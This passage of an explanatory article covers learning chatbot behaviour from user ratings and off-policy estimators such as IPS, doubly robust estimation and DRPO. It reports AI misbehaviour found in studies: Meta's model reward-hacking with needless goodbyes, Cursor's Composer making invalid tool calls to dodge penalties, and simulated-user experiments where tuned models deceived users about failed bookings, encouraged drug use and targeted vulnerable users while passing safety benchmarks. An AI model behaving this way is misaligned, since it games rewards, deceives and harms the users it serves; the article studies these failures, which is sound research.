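Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million responses instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is also less certain than its p-value of 0.034 implies, because Han and colleagues' calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many prompts and may give hearts unusually often.

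The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version.

The goodbyes seem to have come from the pattern of hearts in the training data. Users often leave a heart as they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. When a satisfied user writes "thanks, that's all", the reply is likely to be a goodbye, and the user's satisfaction also makes a heart likely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this kind of confounding.

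The reward model could see the conversation, so it could have learned that goodbyes are welcome only at the end. But the logging policy would rarely have said goodbye to someone who had just said hello, so the logs held few examples of this mistake. Most messages get no heart anyway, so a missing heart on those few would have been weak evidence that the goodbye was unwelcome. In one of the team's examples, a response that thanks the user for chatting and wishes them a wonderful day scores highly as a reply to a greeting. Han and colleagues didn't test this explanation by showing such responses to users at random, but it fits both the data and the model's behaviour.

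The goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. In a million responses, the third version produced "bye" about 21,000 more times than the first. If each of those responses had an extra 0.1% chance of a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts.

A more cheerful tone probably accounts for much of the rest. Responses had more exclamation marks but were about the same length, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The rating itself is the weakness here, because a heart mostly measures warmth. The heart-prediction model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data hardly changed this bias, so the team relied on the separate safety reward instead.

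Before this experiment, the heart-prediction score had looked like a reliable test for new models. Across ten earlier models, its average on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained those models to raise the score, and a score that predicts hearts very well among such models can still reward odd behaviour once a developer optimises for it. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for responses that also score highly on helpfulness, which should permit a goodbye when the user is leaving and discourage it elsewhere.

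### Fifteen versions of a character model

A second Meta team gave users' signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators' comparisons supplied the main reward. The team also trained models to predict five user reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and another message within ten minutes. They ended up using only the predictors for a thumbs-up and another message.

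After the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the product, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much active users did. These figures are weak evidence of quality because people may return to a model that isn't good for them, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

Nie and colleagues found four biases in the users' signals. One was that users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor learned to prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions. The fault is mainly in the rating, which credits the final answer even when the earlier question made it possible.

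Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. This resembles Meta's experience with hearts, and Nie and colleagues compare it to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

The other two biases come more directly from users' influence on the context. Users choose the task and write half the conversation before rating the result, so there are clues to the rating throughout the context. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor could therefore do well by recognising the task, without assessing the response's quality. It could also rely on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

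Within one context, these clues do no harm if they raise every response's score equally. They can cause problems when a response can change what the task appears to be. For example, if the predictor scores everything in a romantic role-play higher, a model might raise its score by turning an ordinary chat romantic. Nie and colleagues don't report this behaviour.

Version 12 was the one that failed, raising breadth by only 0.05% and lowering depth by 2.9%. Yet on prompts from users, the reward model had scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Emoji use had also jumped, but that alone doesn't explain the failure, because it had jumped in version 11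 too, and that version raised depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues don't separate the effect of users' reactions from the effect of annotators' judgments of users' conversations. Version 12 is therefore better evidence about the danger of optimising too hard than about thumbs ratings. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. That threshold is a rule of thumb, since it is based on one failure in eight releases.

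After this failure, the team stopped using users' signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It now uses them only to help rank candidate responses, and adds the best one to the fine-tuning data if its score is high enough. The signals are still biased, but the bias can do less harm because choosing the best of $k$ responses makes any one response at most $k$ times as likely as before. If a model answers one greeting in 10,000 with a goodbye, choosing among eight responses can raise that to at most eight in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, though the KL penalty restrains it. Several rounds of ranking could still produce a larger increase than one round can.

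The team ran an A/B test on two models that started from the same checkpoint, one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is unusually direct evidence that the contexts users and models create together affect the result of training, even when the developer scores fresh responses instead of reusing the logged ones.

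In the other experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it couldn't reward them directly. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. They now clean up the training prompts as well as the rewards. Another possible cause is that the reward model gave higher scores to a chatty tone that tends to come with emojis.

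### What Cursor learned from programmers

Programmers give a different kind of feedback, because they can often tell whether code works. Cursor first trained on such feedback with Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, showing it earns on average

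$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

This kind of training needs responses from the current model, because the update calculation assumes that the model being updated produced the data. Cursor meets this requirement by releasing a new Tab model and collecting new user reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours.

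Cursor, which SpaceX has since renamed Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*), later applied the approach to Composer, a model for longer coding tasks, in cycles of about five hours. In A/B tests, Jackson and colleagues found that the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but whether a programmer keeps the code is a more demanding test of a response than whether a user gives it a heart.

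Composer also learned to game the reward. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, whereas a discarded example has no effect on training, as if it had earned 0. Under these rewards, making an invalid call is better than attempting the task whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

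This was a form of selective rating, except that the model's own output determined which examples counted. The problem came from Cursor's rule for turning users' reactions into data, not from anything the users did.

The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Meta's predictor undervalued clarifying questions and Cursor's reward overvalued them, in both cases because of how the system assigned credit across several turns.

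Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated environment. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and every hack reveals a flaw to fix. This argument fits coding better than conversation, because a programmer notices when Composer stops writing code, but many users enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery. It also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both hacks happened because the reward failed to do that.

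### Simulated users who were easy to manipulate

Before any of these accounts appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated the process with language models in place of users. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, in four kinds of conversation:

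- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave higher ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it.
- In political chats, users rewarded agreement.

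The original model had safety training and seldom behaved badly in most of these settings. After a few rounds of tuning, it encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, played down risks and endorsed extreme opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed similarly.

The ratings were misleading by design, so these results can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. In the more informative experiment, only a small minority of users were easy to manipulate. In the therapy-style chats, 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The tuned model encouraged harm with those users and behaved properly with the other 98%.

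A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would have had little incentive to give harmful encouragement. If such encouragement earns 1 from the vulnerable 2% and −1 from everyone else, its average reward is −0.96. But a model that can recognise the 2% from the context can earn the extra reward from them without losing reward from other users. The targeting also emerged when the descriptions left out gullibility, so the model didn't need that particular clue.

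In this case, the user's influence on the context matters as much as the faulty rating. A model normally has no information about a separate annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When the rater is also the user, the prompt, earlier turns and stored memory give the model information about the person who will rate its response. Williams and colleagues note that annotators who chat with the model themselves reveal similar information.

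Collecting ratings from more people may therefore help the typical user without protecting a small group. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on real conversations and found that data from more users produced stronger reward models. Using such a reward model for further DPO training improved performance on various tasks. But ratings from the 98% do little to protect the 2% if a model can tell the two groups apart.

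Standard tests also missed the problem. The models' scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often hardly changed, and didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing ordinary safety data into each training round didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the data. It improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer, but its behaviour in the therapy-style chats remained harmful.

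Williams and colleagues then tested vetoes, in which an outside judge removes harmful conversations from the training data regardless of how the user rated them. The judge in the experiments was another language model, GPT-4o-mini, although a workshop abstract on the work, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, describes vetoes as a way for external annotators to overrule users. The team tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale, with anything above 2 rejected. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

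Vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the veto was clearly best. In the booking chats, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge had more trouble recognising this as harmful, and users would be less likely to notice it than to notice a missing ticket.

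In the therapy-style and political chats, the judge recognised most of the harmful responses and removed a large share of the conversations. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A veto removes examples, but the user's ratings still determine which of the remaining responses the model learns to prefer. Human annotators might judge the borderline cases better than GPT-4o-mini did, but Williams and colleagues didn't test that.

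## How do propensity weights and doubly robust estimators correct logged data?

An A/B test reliably measures how users rate a new model, but it takes time and exposes people to a model that may be worse. Off-policy evaluation can be used to estimate the same ratings from logged ratings of an older model's responses, but the log contains too many of the responses the older model was likely to produce and too few of the others.

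Statisticians have developed several corrections for this, mostly for surveys, medical records and online advertising. They are easiest to understand in the ordinary case, where raters don't influence the model, everyone rates, and the choice of model doesn't affect which contexts arrive.

### The off-policy evaluation problem

The log holds $n$ entries $(x_i, y_i, s_i)$, each with a context, a response and a rating between 0 and 1. The logging policy $\pi_0$ generated the responses. Let $q(x,y)$ be the average rating that response $y$ gets in context $x$. The developer wants to know the value of a target policy $\pi$, which is the average rating its responses would get:

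$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, q(x,y)$$

Suppose the log holds 1,000 answers to the tablecloth question, 700 about freezing and 300 about ironing. Users approve of freezing 80% of the time and of ironing 70% of the time, so the logged approval rate is 77%. The target policy would recommend ironing in 80% of its answers, which gives it a value of $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 72\%$. The log contains the data needed to calculate this value, but it has more freezing answers and fewer ironing answers than the target policy would produce.

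### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, corrects the proportions by multiplying each rating by its importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

In the example, each freezing answer gets a weight of $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$ and each ironing answer a weight of $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$. The 560 approvals of freezing then count as 160 and the 210 approvals of ironing count as 560, for a total of 720 out of 1,000, or 72%.

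Averaging one term of the sum over the logging policy's random draws shows why this works in general:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[w s] &= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\, q(x,y) \\ &= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, q(x,y) = V(\pi)\end{aligned}$$

The propensity cancels, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many logs of the same size. The cancellation requires coverage. If the target policy gives a response that the logging policy never gave, that response is missing from the first sum, and no weight can restore it. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that it is then easy to construct cases in which learning fails however large the log is.

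The propensities must also be specific to the context. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (Atan, Zame and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a well-known medical example with 700 kidney-stone patients. Open surgery succeeded for 78% of those who had it, and a keyhole procedure succeeded for 83%. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). It looked worse overall because 77% of the patients with large stones had it, compared with 24% of those with small stones, just as the larger chatbot model looked worse because users saved it for hard questions. Dividing each success by the propensity for that size of stone gives 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole procedure, the reverse of the raw figures.

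This correction is valid only if nothing except stone size affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Atan and colleagues note that nobody can check this condition, or coverage, from the observed data alone. A chatbot company has an advantage over a hospital here, because its model draws responses at random with probabilities the company can compute.

### Large weights

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value. Suppose the logging policy recommends white spirit once in 1,000 answers, the target policy always recommends it, and 70% of users approve of it. A log of 10,000 answers will contain about ten such recommendations, each with a weight of 1,000, and every approval adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is about 26 points, and a log with 13 approvals would give an estimate of 130%.

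The average weight is always 1, but the variance depends on the average squared weight, which in a single context is

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The propensity weight grows without limit as the logging policy gives less probability to a response that the target policy favours. Language models are especially prone to large weights because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the target policy makes each token of a 200-token answer only 2% more likely than the logging policy does, the answer's weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

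One remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above some cap $M$ with $M$. With a cap of 100, the standard error in the white-spirit example falls to 2.6 points, but the estimate averages 7% when the true value is 70%. For ratings between 0 and 1, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, so it makes developers too cautious about unusual policies. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest a cap near the ratio of the largest propensity in the log to the smallest. That suits problems with a modest number of options, but for long texts the ratio would be so large that the cap would rarely apply.

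They also address a problem with choosing the policy that has the highest estimate among many. Estimates are noisiest for policies that differ greatly from the logging policy, so one of these policies may score highest by chance. Their method, counterfactual risk minimization, subtracts from each estimate a penalty proportional to its standard error, so a policy with a noisier estimate needs a higher one to be chosen.

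**Self-normalising.** Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the white-spirit example, this is the approval rate among the ten or so relevant answers. Its standard error is about 15 points, and it cannot exceed 100%. The estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

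In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims show that this matters even more in training than in evaluation. In one example, there are 1,000 possible prompts with 1,000 possible responses each. For every prompt, one response earns a reward of 2 and the others earn 1, and the logging policy chooses among them at random. If no prompt appears twice in the log, a policy that repeats the logged responses gets an IPS estimate of at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2.

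Subtracting the same constant from every reward can change which policy IPS ranks highest, even though it doesn't change the policies' true order. Subtracting 2 from rewards of 2 and 1, for example, gives 0 and −1, and a policy that avoids every logged response then gets an estimate of 0, the highest possible. So whether a developer codes thumbs as 1 and 0 or as 0 and −1 can determine which policy IPS selects. Self-normalising prevents this, because a constant added to every rating adds the same constant to every estimate. With the original rewards, the policy that repeats the log would then score about 1, which is what the logged responses earned.

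### The direct method

A developer can also avoid weights altogether. The direct method fits a model $\hat q(x,y)$ that predicts ratings, then averages its predictions over the responses that the target policy would give:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\, \hat q(x_i, y)$$

For a language model, the inner sum has too many terms to compute, so the developer samples some responses and averages their predicted ratings. Meta's average heart-prediction score for new models was such an estimate. Reinforcement learning against a reward model also uses predicted ratings in place of real ones.

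The direct method usually has low variance because it involves no large weights. Its bias is the average error of $\hat q$ on the target policy's responses. This error can be large because the developer fits the rating model without reference to the target policy, so the model may be most accurate on responses that the target policy rarely gives (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*).

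### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged ratings to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,y) + \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\big(s_i - \hat q(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\pi_0$ is the propensity the developer uses, which may differ from the true one. The second term is an IPS estimate of how far the rating model's predictions fall below the actual ratings.

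Two errors determine the bias. Let $\Delta = \hat q - q$ be the rating model's error, and let $\rho = \pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ be the true propensity divided by the assumed one. Both depend on $x$ and $y$. Averaging over the logging policy's draws turns the weight in the second term into $\pi\rho$ and the difference between rating and prediction into $-\Delta$, so

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}] &= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big[q + \Delta - \rho\Delta\big] \\ &= V(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,(1-\rho)\,\Delta\end{aligned}$$

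The bias is an average of products, so it vanishes if either the rating model is right ($\Delta = 0$) or the propensities are right ($\rho = 1$). A company that knows its propensities exactly therefore gets an unbiased estimate even with a very inaccurate rating model, provided that it fits the model on separate data.

Suppose the rating model in the tablecloth example wrongly predicts 90% approval for freezing and 50% for ironing. Suppose also that the developer thinks the logging policy's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3. The true value is still 72%, and the estimators give the following averages:

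| Estimator | Both right | Rating model wrong | Propensities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 72% | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Direct method | 72% | 58% | 72% | 58% |
| Doubly robust | 72% | 72% | 72% | 68% |

When both components are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be more biased than the direct method. If the assumed propensities were all a third of the true ones, $1-\rho$ would be −2, and the bias would be twice the size of the direct method's.

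Clipping is safer with a rating model than with IPS alone. Capping a weight has the same effect as using a propensity that is too high, so $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. Each response's error then shrinks or stays the same, but the errors may no longer cancel out. Where coverage is poor, the estimate moves towards the rating model's prediction, not towards zero as it would with IPS alone.

A good rating model also reduces variance, because the large weights multiply the prediction errors instead of the whole ratings. But *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that some variance remains even with a perfect rating model, unless ratings are perfectly predictable. Thumbs are far from predictable, so in the white-spirit example a perfect rating model would reduce the standard error only from 26 points to about 15, no better than self-normalising.

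Dudík, Langford and Li tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a simulated log by choosing a label at random for every example and revealing only whether that label was correct. Over 500 repetitions, IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, as the theory predicts, while the direct method had a much larger bias. The doubly robust estimates also varied less than those from IPS, and training with them produced better classifiers. The datasets had between 4 and 26 labels and the logging policy chose uniformly, so no propensity was below 1 in 26. These conditions are more favourable than a chatbot's, where the probability of a particular paragraph may be many orders of magnitude smaller.

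### Logs from a system that never varies

Machine translation researchers applied these methods to text before chatbots were common and faced a worse coverage problem. A commercial translation system normally shows only its most probable translation. Every logged translation then has a propensity of 1 and every alternative 0, so the weights can't correct anything.

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, asked whether a developer could still learn from such a log. If ratings are positive, a system can maximise the obvious objective, the average of each logged rating multiplied by the new system's probability of the same translation, by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Self-normalising fixes this, since raising the probability of a poor translation now lowers the average.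 The system can still score well by concentrating on the few best-rated translations and neglecting every other sentence in the log. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a reward model that also scores alternative translations, as the doubly robust estimator does.

They tested this on German talks and French news, with simulated ratings that measured each translation's overlap with a human one. The scores below are in BLEU, a standard measure of this overlap that runs from 0 to 100. The last row shows a system tuned on the human translations.

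| System | Talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from ratings | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Self-normalised | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| With reward model | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| With reward model, weighted to reduce variance | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Tuned on human translations | +2.8 | +2.8 |

Learning instead from randomly sampled translations gave similar gains. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that variety in the input made up for the lack of randomness in the output. The system may translate the same word differently in different sentences, so the log as a whole still contains alternatives. A chatbot that nearly always gives its most likely answer would produce a similar log. The log's variety would then come from users' prompts rather than random sampling, which makes that variety far less reliable if users who phrase things differently also rate differently.

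The same experiments show that these estimators can be unreliable for evaluation. Lawrence and colleagues sampled translations of 10,000 sentences at random and used the ratings to estimate the score of the system tuned on human translations. Self-normalised weights overestimated it by 4.0 points on the talks and underestimated it by 7.8 on the news. The doubly robust version overestimated it by 8.0 and 6.6, and the variance-reducing version by 6.1 and 1.0. The best and worst systems differed by less than 3 points, so most of these estimates were too inaccurate to choose between them. The rating model tended to overestimate quality, and the normalised weights did not fully correct this bias.

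### Correct weights and poor ratings

Real user ratings can be less consistent than simulated ones. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from eBay, where shoppers could give one to five stars to Spanish translations of English product titles. The log held 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' ($-0.05$). The annotators hardly agreed with one another either, so the task was hard for everybody. Shoppers may also have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase.

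Kreutzer and colleagues used Lawrence and colleagues' methods to train a neural translation system on this log. The system scored 28.4 BLEU before training, 28.2 after training with self-normalising, and 28.4 with the added reward model. Replacing the ratings with random numbers also gave 28.2. The reward model gave higher scores to the system trained with it, but only because it overrated translations with serious mistakes.

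Ordinary fine-tuning on the logged translations did far better. Training on the five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, but a random sample of the same size reached 34.2 and the full log reached 34.5. The system had improved because it saw eBay titles, and the star ratings had added almost nothing.

Shoppers' behaviour was more useful. The team collected 164,065 cases in which someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, then rewarded the system for using words from the search. The resulting system scored 34.5 BLEU, hardly better than fine-tuning alone. But its titles contained more of the words people had searched for, scoring 68% on the team's measure, compared with 63% after fine-tuning on the same data without this reward. The improvement is real but narrow, because the system was rewarded for the same word matches that the measure counts.

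Importance weights correct how often each response appears in the data. They can't correct ratings that measure something other than the quality of the response, such as a rating of a shopping experience used to judge a translation, or a thumbs-up given to GPT-4o for flattery.

### Numerical ratings of generated text

In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) brought the doubly robust approach to large language models. They consider datasets in which each reader gives one text a numerical rating. If an experimenter assigns texts to readers at random, the probability of each assignment is known and serves as the propensity. Their first method, causal preference optimization (CPO), maximises an IPS estimate. The second, DR-CPO, adds a model that predicts ratings.

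Combining the two parts is useful because they can use different data. The weighted part needs a randomised dataset, which may be small. The prediction model can learn from a much larger dataset in which readers chose their own texts, because the weighted part corrects the model's errors.

Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 choose between the resulting texts. On a dataset of social media comments labelled for hate speech, DR-CPO beat both a model trained on predicted ratings alone and one only fine-tuned on the comments. It also beat CPO, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On a dataset about the Hong Kong protests, where readers rated their support for American involvement from 0 to 100, CPO did better than DR-CPO. These ratings were hard to predict, so the prediction model may have added more noise than it removed.

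In the most relevant test, the team trained the prediction model on Hong Kong ratings with their signs flipped, so that it learned to prefer the worst texts. This made the model trained on predicted ratings alone significantly worse. DR-CPO improved slightly, and the team couldn't explain the improvement.

In their experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced the known assignment probabilities with estimates from a fine-tuned language model. This worked better in practice, but the theoretical guarantee for known propensities no longer applies. The judgments were also noisy. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but both agreement levels were low.

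### Paired preferences and DRPO

Lin and colleagues left paired comparisons to future work. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, supplied a method for them, called doubly robust preference optimization or DRPO. With pairs there is no rating to average, so they define the value of a policy as the probability that its response beats one from the reference policy:

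$$p^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g^*(x, y, y')\big]$$

Here $g^*(x,y,y')$ is the true probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. The reference policy is also the logging policy. DRPO doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model to hold, and neither does IPO, which maximises the same quantity given unlimited data.

Each record contains a prompt $X$, two responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and a label $Z$, which is 1 if the rater preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Write $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the responses' importance weights and $\hat g$ for a model that predicts preferences. The three estimators average the following quantities over the log:

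$$\begin{aligned}\text{Direct:}\quad & \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat g(X,y,Y_1) + \hat g(X,y,Y_2)\big] \\ \text{Importance sampling:}\quad & \tfrac12\big[w_1 Z + w_2(1-Z)\big] \\ \text{Doubly robust:}\quad & \text{direct} + \tfrac12\,(w_1 - w_2)\big[Z - \hat g(X,Y_1,Y_2)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The factor $w_1 - w_2$ appears because each comparison counts twice, once from either response's point of view, which reduces the variance.

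Suppose users prefer ironing to freezing 60% of the time, the reference policy gives ironing with probability 0.3, and the target policy always gives it. The target's answer is compared with a freezing answer 70% of the time and another ironing answer 30% of the time, so its true value is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 57\%$. A preference model that rates the two answers equally gives a direct estimate of 50%. An ironing answer has a weight of $1/0.3$ and a freezing answer a weight of 0, so only mixed pairs contribute to the correction. They make up 42% of the log, and the preference model underrates ironing by 0.1 on each. The correction is therefore $0.42 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{0.3} \times 0.1 = 0.07$, which raises the doubly robust estimate to 57%.

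Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimator's mean squared error. Let $\varepsilon_g$ be the typical error of the preference model and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the typical relative error in the assumed reference policy. The mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{SEB} + O\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_g}{n}\Big) + O\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}}{n}\Big) + O\big(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}^2\, \varepsilon_g^2\big)$$

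The semi-parametric efficiency bound (SEB) is the smallest error that any well-behaved estimator could achieve, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The next two terms also go to zero as the log grows. The last term contains the product of the two components' errors, so it is zero if either component is right, but otherwise it remains even as the log grows.

To train a policy, DRPO maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. The guarantee for the trained policy again contains the product $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\varepsilon_g$. If Bradley-Terry holds, the corresponding bound for RLHF contains the reward model's error on its own, and the bound for DPO contains the reference policy's error on its own. These bounds limit how badly each method can do, so they don't prove that DRPO does better in any given case.

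### Tests of DRPO

Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator in a controlled experiment on IMDb film reviews. A small language model wrote the reviews, and a classifier preferred the more positive one in each pair. The target policy was a DPO-trained model whose true probability of beating the reference policy was 0.681. They made the preference model inaccurate by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the propensities inaccurate by taking them from a version of the language model that had not been fine-tuned on reviews.

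Averaged over 500 simulations, the estimate's error was large when both components were wrong, and it hardly shrank beyond 800 comparisons. The error was much smaller when either component was right, and close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both were right. These results confirm the algebra in a setting that meets its assumptions.

The team then trained models on two public datasets and had GPT-4o compare their answers. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts to summarise, the available reference policy didn't match the one that had produced the data. DRPO beat ordinary RLHF, DPO and seven DPO variants, with win rates against the variants from 57.5% (ORPO) to 98.5% (IPO). IPO has the same goal as DRPO, so the 98.5% may partly reflect the settings the team used for IPO.

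On HH-RLHF, where the Bradley-Terry model may fit badly, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with RLHF when both used the same Bradley-Terry reward model, but it only about matched DPO. With a more flexible preference model, it did better than both. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, it about matched the DPO variants designed for noisy labels and did better than the rest.

These results suggest that the correction helps when the reference policy or preference model is somewhat wrong. They don't isolate the value of exact propensities. Training also clipped the importance weights, so the policies in these tests were not trained with the unbiased estimator.

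### Reducing variance without importance weights

An overlapping team proposed a related method that needs no ratios of probabilities. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, correct the loss used to fit a reward model, and the same correction works for DPO. They first train a more flexible auxiliary model, which gives the probability $\hat p(z)$ of each possible label $z$ for a pair. With $\ell$ as the ordinary loss, they then minimise

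$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{logged pairs}}\Big[\ell(Z) - \sum_z \hat p(z)\,\ell(z)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fresh pairs}}\Big[\sum_z \hat p(z)\,\ell(z)\Big]$$

The fresh pairs combine the logged prompts with new responses sampled from the reference policy, and they need no ratings. If the reference policy produced the log, the two sums involving $\hat p$ cancel on average, so the auxiliary model introduces no bias. If the auxiliary model's predictions are also good, they remove much of the variance that comes from which responses happened to be logged.

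Ye and colleagues prove that this reduces the error when the main reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences. When the main model is correct, the method makes no difference in large samples. In tests on HH-RLHF, its responses beat those of nine other methods 53% to 98% of the time.

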